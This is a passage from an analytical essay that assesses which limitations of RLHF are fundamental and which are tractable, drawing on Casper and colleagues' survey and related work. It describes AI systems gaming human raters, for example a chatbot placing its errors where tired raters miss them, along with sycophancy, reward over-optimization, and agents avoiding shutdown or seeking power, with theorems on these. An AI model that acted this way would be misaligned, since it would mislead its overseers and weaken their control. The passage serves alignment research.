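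Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also doubt that better selection would make raters representative. They argue that even globally diverse raters have a reason to give the ratings they think their mostly American employers want, and that anyone with the skills and equipment for the job is already unusual. A company could respond by changing how it pays and supervises raters. This would still be RLHF, but it isn't quite improved methodology in the survey's sense.

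Another of the paper's examples is a chatbot that says "I'm sorry". People like the phrase, so training encourages it, but it gives some users a false idea of what they are talking to. This seems easier to fix than the paper suggests, since a developer could tell raters to score such phrases lower. Users might still confide in the chatbot and trust it too much, which rating instructions can't control.

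The critics' strongest claim is that aligning AI with human values is impossible as a purely technical task, because values differ between communities and keep changing. The survey already accepts much of this by labelling the problem of diverse societies fundamental, and it covers governance separately, so the objection applies to the labels more than to the survey as a whole. It doesn't show that any problem the survey labels tractable is really fundamental. Their proposals are largely about institutions, and include relying on smaller models built for a limited purpose instead of large general-purpose ones. Someone could accept all of the survey's labels and still think it left out the most important problems.

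### How many labels should move

There is a good case for relabelling two of the thirteen tractable problems as fundamental. Partial observability should be labelled fundamental for agents whose work nobody can fully follow, but remain tractable for short answers. Adversarial exploitability should also be labelled fundamental if misgeneralization keeps its current label. The tractable label is mostly right for lapses and biases, and it is right for mode collapse.

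The evaluation of reward models may be a third such problem, because the people who judge the tests may share the raters' blind spots. Where raters can't see or follow what an agent did, a more expensive evaluation by the same kind of rater won't find the fault. This comes from partial observability, though, and spending more does solve the problem where raters can check the work. Most of the remaining problems, such as unstable reinforcement learning, the biases of the base model and the timing of fresh labels, are matters of engineering or data, and the theorems about partial views, attention and agreement don't apply to them.

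Neither the theorists nor the sociotechnical critics discussed here argue that most of the problems labelled tractable should be relabelled fundamental. Lang and colleagues ask for caution about RLHF when raters have only partial information, and Xing wants raters to give more attention to the comparisons that matter. Shapira and colleagues come closest to questioning the whole approach. They trace sycophancy to people's preferences, not to a fault in the reward model, and take this as evidence in favour of feedback from written rules or other AI systems. Even so, they work out in detail a correction that a developer could add to RLHF.

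## Is the line between fundamental and tractable arbitrary?

Changing two or three labels would leave the distinction in place, but a more basic worry is that the line is arbitrary and another careful group could have drawn it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues partly concede this by calling the distinction soft. They also give some pairs of problems opposite labels for nearly the same reason. In addition, people disagree about what counts as RLHF, many of the problems also affect other methods, and later readers have sorted the problems differently.

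### Similar reasons, opposite labels

In their appendix, Casper and colleagues write that raters' simple mistakes "can never fully be overcome", and label them tractable. They also write that human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome", and label the gaming of raters fundamental. Judged on those reasons alone, both problems should have the same label.

They do explain the difference by arguing that fallibility matters more when a policy is under pressure to win approval. If a rater misclicks on one pair in 20 regardless of what the answers contain, a chatbot can't write answers that cause more misclicks. Training can only exploit mistakes that depend on something the chatbot controls.

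Many of the raters' careless mistakes depend on the answer they are reading. Suppose raters read ten-paragraph answers and tire halfway through, so they catch 80% of the errors in the first five paragraphs and 30% of those in the last five. If a chatbot spreads its errors evenly, the raters miss 45% of them. If it learns to leave its shakiest claims until the end, so that all its errors fall in the last five paragraphs, they miss 70%, although they read as carefully as before. Casper and colleagues call raters' lack of attention tractable and a chatbot's gaming of raters fundamental, but this example involves both. Wen and colleagues' experiment is ambiguous in the same way, since the models learned to mislead people who had three minutes to check a long passage.

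Optimization pressure therefore justifies a slightly different line, between mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit and mistakes that it can't. Some of the exploitable ones can still be fixed. The developer could hire a second rater who starts at paragraph six. The chatbot might then learn to exploit the fact that nobody checks the numbers in tables, and the developer would have to fix that as well. Casper and colleagues are probably right that this never quite ends, but the remaining weaknesses might eventually be too small to matter.

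It is also odd that Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental but the expense of evaluating reward models tractable, since both take people's time and come out of the same budget.

Evaluation usually needs far fewer judgments than training. Suppose a careful judgment of a long conversation costs \$50. A developer needs about 1,100 judgments, or \$55,000, to estimate how often people approve of a chatbot's conversations to within three percentage points. Twenty thousand training examples at the same price would cost \$1 million. But this saving applies only to measuring average quality. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would need about 30,000 judgments, or \$1.5 million.

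The fundamental shortage of money also affects the tractable problems. Casper and colleagues warn that tight budgets push companies to cut corners, for example by using free data from their own users, which can be biased or even poisoned. They list both problems as tractable, but the remedies cost money that a developer may not have.

### Where RLHF ends

Whether a limitation is labeled fundamental or tractable depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues require three parts: human feedback, a reward model fitted to it, and a policy optimized with reinforcement learning.

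The boundary can move a long way depending on what counts as RLHF. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* credits a researcher known as Davidad with the distinction between "vanilla" and "broadly construed" RLHF. In the broad sense, RLHF is one part of a larger plan and could include almost anything that helps raters judge better. A comment Segerie collected there complains that RLHF is "just a fancy word for preference learning", which leaves open most of what determines the AI's reward.

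Recursive reward modelling is a hard case for this distinction. It begins with an ordinary round of RLHF. The trained system then helps people judge the next one, and the cycle repeats. Every round has all three parts of the survey's definition of RLHF, so if the method worked, the difficulty of judging hard tasks would be tractable under a literal reading of that definition.

But people who work on alignment often treat recursive reward modelling as a successor to RLHF. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, the forum post that announced the survey, Paul Christiano described RLHF in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. The post names recursive reward modelling and debate as examples of that later work.

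Here is how several methods compare with the definition.

| Method | What people contribute | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | RLHF by the survey's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Comparisons of answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judgments made with help from an earlier system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional AI | Comparisons for helpfulness, written principles for harmlessness | Yes | Yes | Partly |
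| Rubrics with an AI judge | Written criteria, or checks on them | No, an AI judge scores the answers | Yes | Probably not |
| Direct scoring by people | A score for every output in training | No | Yes | No |
| Direct preference optimization | Comparisons of answers | No | No | No |

Constitutional AI is only partly RLHF because Anthropic trained its single preference model on both people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI system's judgments of harmlessness (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Model Alignment*). Segerie suggested that AI feedback might solve all four of the compendium's problems with human feedback, partly because it wouldn't need people, but the original version of Constitutional AI still needed them to judge helpfulness. Casper and colleagues argue that AI feedback depends on people anyway, since people write the prompts and the AI judge learned from human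 text. By that argument, nearly every language model would fall within the boundary of RLHF.

Other writers define the scope of RLHF differently. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as reinforcement learning that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. That definition doesn't require a reward model, so it would include direct scoring by people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses direct preference optimization and AI feedback under the heading of RLHF's limitations, although the first has no separate reward model and the second may have no human raters. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues group human and AI feedback as "Reinforcement Learning from Feedback".

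The choice of definition matters most for the four feedback problems that Casper and colleagues label fundamental. Those problems exist because human raters have limited skill, can be fooled, cost money and find detailed feedback tiring. If the definition of RLHF allows AI judges, a developer can replace or assist the raters and still be using RLHF, so all four labels become open to dispute. The developer would then face the AI judge's limits, which might be better or worse than the raters'.

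The other six fundamental problems are much less sensitive to the definition. Groups with conflicting values still conflict if an AI judge reads their views from a rubric, and datasets remain finite. Removing the reward model doesn't help much either. Shen and colleagues suggest that one method that trains directly on preference data could avoid reward hacking, but later experiments found that direct preference optimization over-optimizes much as RLHF does.

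Casper and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about the boundary. They label the biases of the base model tractable because developers can build better base models. But developers do this before RLHF begins, sometimes by filtering or marking the training text. If a change made before RLHF can keep a problem tractable, it seems that a change made alongside it, such as adding a program that checks the answers before raters see them, should too.

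In the survey's defence, any claim about what a method can't do depends on how the method is defined, and Casper and colleagues at least stated their definition. A reader who prefers a broader one can revise the four feedback labels and keep the rest. Confusion arises when people apply labels made under one definition to another. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) extends the survey's limitations to all preference-based training, including Constitutional AI, but the survey's reasons about tired or costly human raters don't obviously apply to an AI judge.

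### Problems that other methods share

Casper and colleagues say that some challenges are rather specific to RLHF, such as jointly training the reward model and the policy. They label both joint-training problems tractable. They describe many other problems as instances of broader ones in machine learning, and some as problems of alignment itself. So the clearest examples of problems specific to RLHF are ones they expect developers to fix, while many of the problems they call fundamental also affect other methods.

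Any replacement for RLHF that depends on people's time will still involve a trade-off between cost and quality. Researchers running a medical trial also have to choose between enrolling more patients and examining each one more closely.

The trade-off between rich and efficient feedback is also general, although it is less strict than "unavoidable" suggests. A rater who chooses between two answers gives at most one bit of information, or half a bit per answer read. A rater who ranks four answers picks one of 24 possible orders, which gives up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, or more than one bit per answer read.

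If reading takes up most of a rater's time, ranking four answers gives more information per task and per hour than comparing two. Casper and colleagues mention rankings as a form of comparison but don't discuss this advantage. The trade-off between richness and efficiency returns as rankings get longer, because ranking 20 long answers would exhaust a rater. But a developer who uses only pairs may be able to get more information from the same working hours by switching to short rankings, without giving anything up.

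The survey's definition suggests that some method other than RLHF could overcome a fundamental problem, but nobody has a method that removes the cost of people's time or makes two opposed groups agree. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement in society limits alignment in general. In these cases, the label "fundamental" is true of RLHF but would be equally true of the alternatives.

One reply is that a developer using RLHF has the problem whether or not competing methods share it, just as a bridge engineer has to allow for wind even though wind affects every bridge. Another is that a problem can be much worse for some methods than for others. When a model is trained on mathematics answers that a program checks, each judgment costs almost nothing, so there is little tradeoff between cost and quality. Shen and colleagues think that supervised methods, which train directly on good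 examples or rankings, generalize worse to unfamiliar data than reinforcement learning does. If so, a developer who abandoned RLHF to avoid misgeneralization could end up with more of it.

### Does reinforcement learning lead to power-seeking?

Power-seeking is the fundamental problem with the least connection to human feedback. In discussing it, Casper and colleagues cite a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues. The theorem concerns agents that can see everything in a simplified world and always act optimally for their reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. They prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, most rewards make it best to move towards situations that keep more options open.

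Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the final outcome. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on. If staying on led to 1,000 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99.9%. This result doesn't depend on the agent valuing survival.

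However, the theorem is based on a count of possible rewards, and a developer doesn't choose among them at random. If raters prefer agents that let people switch them off, and the reward model learns this, the reward will be one of the six in which switching off is best. Segerie thought this would be fairly easy to arrange, because people can recognise an agent that allows itself to be turned off and reward it with ordinary RLHF.

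The theorem also describes optimal policies, whereas RLHF usually stops well short of the best possible policy for its reward. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has few later options to protect, so the theorem is more relevant to agents that work for days and control money or computers.

Later work partly closes these gaps. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and require only that changing its target can redirect its choices. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, consider an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

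That result depends on the training rewards not determining what the agent should do in the new situation. Many goals fit what happened in training, and most of them favour staying on for the same reason as in the example with 24 orders. So power-seeking in a trained network looks like a case of policy misgeneralization, and there is reason to expect that the errors will tend to be dangerous. Raters can discourage the behaviour in situations they see, but they can't guarantee what the agent will do elsewhere.

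Direct evidence from language models was limited when Casper and colleagues wrote. Shen and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which larger and more fine-tuned models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. But a model's answers to questions about its desires aren't a good guide to what it would do with a real computer. The theorem gives developers a good reason to look for power-seeking, but it doesn't prove that RLHF can't prevent it. The case for calling power-seeking fundamental depends mainly on the argument about unfamiliar situations, which Casper and colleagues already list as a separate problem.

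### Readers who sort the problems differently

Casper and colleagues first labeled a reward model's misgeneralization as tractable in their survey and later changed the label, which suggests that they found the case hard to decide. Shen and colleagues list it as tractable in their summary of the survey, but they probably copied the label correctly from the earlier version, so their list isn't evidence of an independent disagreement.

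Their description of the categories does differ from the original. They say that tractable problems can be solved within RLHF, while Casper and colleagues say only that better methods could reasonably address them. They also say that fundamental problems have to be solved by other methods of outer alignment (giving a system training goals that match what people want). This implies that such methods exist or will exist, which Casper and colleagues don't claim.

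A more recent paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), misreads Casper and colleagues more seriously. It says they contrast tractable reward-model problems with irreducible ones that come from people's inability to judge superhuman or very long work, but Casper and colleagues label four of the five reward-model problems fundamental. The mistake is understandable, because people's inability to supervise an AI whose work they don't understand probably seems more fundamental than a badly fitted reward model.

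To test whether the line is arbitrary, one could give several researchers the definition and the 23 problems, without the labels, and see how often they agree. This would be a better test than misreadings and copied labels. People who assigned the labels at random, in the survey's proportions of thirteen to ten, would agree on about 51% of the problems. Agreement of 90% would suggest that the definition largely determines the labels, while 60% would suggest that they depend mostly on who applies them.

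### A trilemma as a formal line

A mathematical definition could keep the labels from depending on readers' judgment. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *Position*, a workshop paper on what they call the alignment trilemma. They argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, resist attacks and changing conditions, and remain affordable to train. If this were proved, there would be formal grounds for calling RLHF's failure to do all three fundamental.

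They define each property. A policy $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-representative if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[V_h(\pi)\right] - \hat{V}(\pi)\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on the policy, the average is over the whole population, and $\hat{V}(\pi)$ is the reward model's estimate. A policy is $\delta$-robust if its average value stays above some minimum, $V_{\min}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ when conditions change at random. A procedure is polynomially tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$. This differs from the survey's meaning of "tractable", since a problem could need only modest computation and still be impossible to fix within RLHF.

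The first definition doesn't capture what its name suggests, because it measures whether the developer knows the average value people place on a chatbot, not how the chatbot treats minorities. Suppose half the population values a chatbot at 10 and the other half at 0. If the reward model estimates its value at 5, the estimate is exactly right and the chatbot counts as perfectly representative, although it is useless to half the people.

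Estimating the average doesn't take very many people either. If people can score a chatbot accurately on a scale from 0 to 1, then under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number is the same whether the population is a town of a million people or the whole world. If the developer wants estimates that good for a million candidate chatbots at once, it rises to about 88,000. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation needs 10 to 100 million samples. Finding a random sample of humanity would be difficult, and people's scores aren't that reliable, but neither problem comes from the size of the population.

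The robustness definition has a similar weakness. It draws the changed conditions at random, whereas an attacker picks the worst one available. A developer who tried about 3,000 random changes and saw no failures could claim with 95% confidence to meet a $\delta$ of 0.001. But that would be little evidence that the system could withstand a determined attacker, which is presumably what is meant when the requirement is described as covering worst cases.

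A chatbot that gives every user the same polite refusal seems to meet all three definitions. It takes little computation to train, and the developer can estimate its average value from a sample of people. No attack on its inputs can change what it does, so it is robust as long as $V_{\min}$ is no higher than the value people place on the refusal. To rule this out, the trilemma would have to require that the chatbot be useful, and Sahoo and colleagues don't say how high the minimum should be.

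Their main quantitative claim is that a system that meets both the representativeness and robustness targets needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\kappa \cdot 2^{d_{\text{context}}}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

operations, where $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions of context that affect people's values. They say in the abstract that they prove this, but they state the bound without deriving it, and the trilemma itself appears as an informal statement followed by a discussion of each pair of properties. In their section on limitations, they describe the bounds as complexity sketches that rely on worst-case reasoning.

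If $n$ is the size of the population, as it seems to be, the formula also oddly implies that a larger population makes the task require less computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.001$, 50 dimensions and $\kappa = 1$, the bound for a million people is about $10^{16}$ operations, which matches the bottom of the range Sahoo and colleagues give. For eight billion people it falls to about $10^{12}$. A single high-end AI chip can do $10^{16}$ simple operations in about ten seconds, so the bottom of the range would be no obstacle, but the top, $10^{51}$, would be far out of reach. The difference comes mostly from $d_{\text{context}}$, since each extra dimension doubles the bound, and they don't measure it for any real population.

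The factor $2^{d_{\text{context}}}$ makes sense if each combination of circumstances needs separate treatment. With 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is about medicine, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. But if each feature raises or lowers an answer's value by some amount, a reward model needs only 51 numbers, or 1,276 if every pair of features can also interact. Real preferences are more complicated than that, but they have a good deal of structure, which is why reward models work at all. We therefore can't infer much about them from a lower bound that assumes no structure.

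Sahoo and colleagues' account of current practice is also doubtful. They say that RLHF projects collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples, but Anthropic's 2022 project had about 140,000 comparisons after its first two rounds. They also give rough values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for existing systems but acknowledge that these values lack empirical validation.

One example in the paper helps explain why formal results don't settle whether a limitation is fundamental or tractable. Sahoo and colleagues mention a proof by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that a single reward can't capture the preferences of diverse people. The same work introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users and optimises for the worst-off one. The proof therefore led directly to a method with more than one reward model, which is still RLHF under most definitions. To prove a limitation fundamental, a theorem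 would have to cover every variant that the definition admits. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that Constitutional AI and debate face similar trade-offs, but they don't analyse either.

### What a soft line can still do

The labels are still useful to a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard outside RLHF. The developer doesn't need to be certain that a problem is fundamental. Suppose a separate monitoring system costs \$1 million and would prevent a failure that costs \$20 million. It is worth buying if the chance that RLHF leaves the problem unsolved is above 5%. If the monitor would catch only half of the failures, the threshold is 10%. People can reasonably disagree about whether misgeneralization is fundamental and still agree that the chance of some remaining at release is well above 10%.

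The same calculation gives a different result for random misclicks, which a developer can average away before release. Problems at the two ends of the range therefore call for different decisions, even if there is no exact point at which a problem changes category. For cases in between, there is reason to prefer the safeguard, as long as its drawbacks are small compared with the harm from the failure.

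The reasons for calling a limitation fundamental or tractable can also help a developer choose a safeguard. If raters can't judge the work, adding similar raters won't help much, but a program that tests the result might. If the training data left out unfamiliar situations, monitoring after release is more useful than more testing on the old questions. If two groups want incompatible things, the company or a regulator needs a fair procedure for choosing between them, because a technical safeguard can't settle the conflict.

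Developers usually begin with a symptom. In a table of common failures, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a reward that rises while human preference falls, gives over-optimization as the likely cause, and recommends checking fresh human evaluations, drift from the starting model and adversarial prompts. A developer can do all of that without deciding whether the problem is fundamental. That question starts to matter when the usual repairs haven't worked. If raters still approve wrong drug doses after more training, clearer instructions and help from an AI critic, the developer can't be sure that a fourth repair would fail. But it can have a pharmacist or a dose-checking program check the chatbot's doses before they reach patients while it looks for a repair that works.
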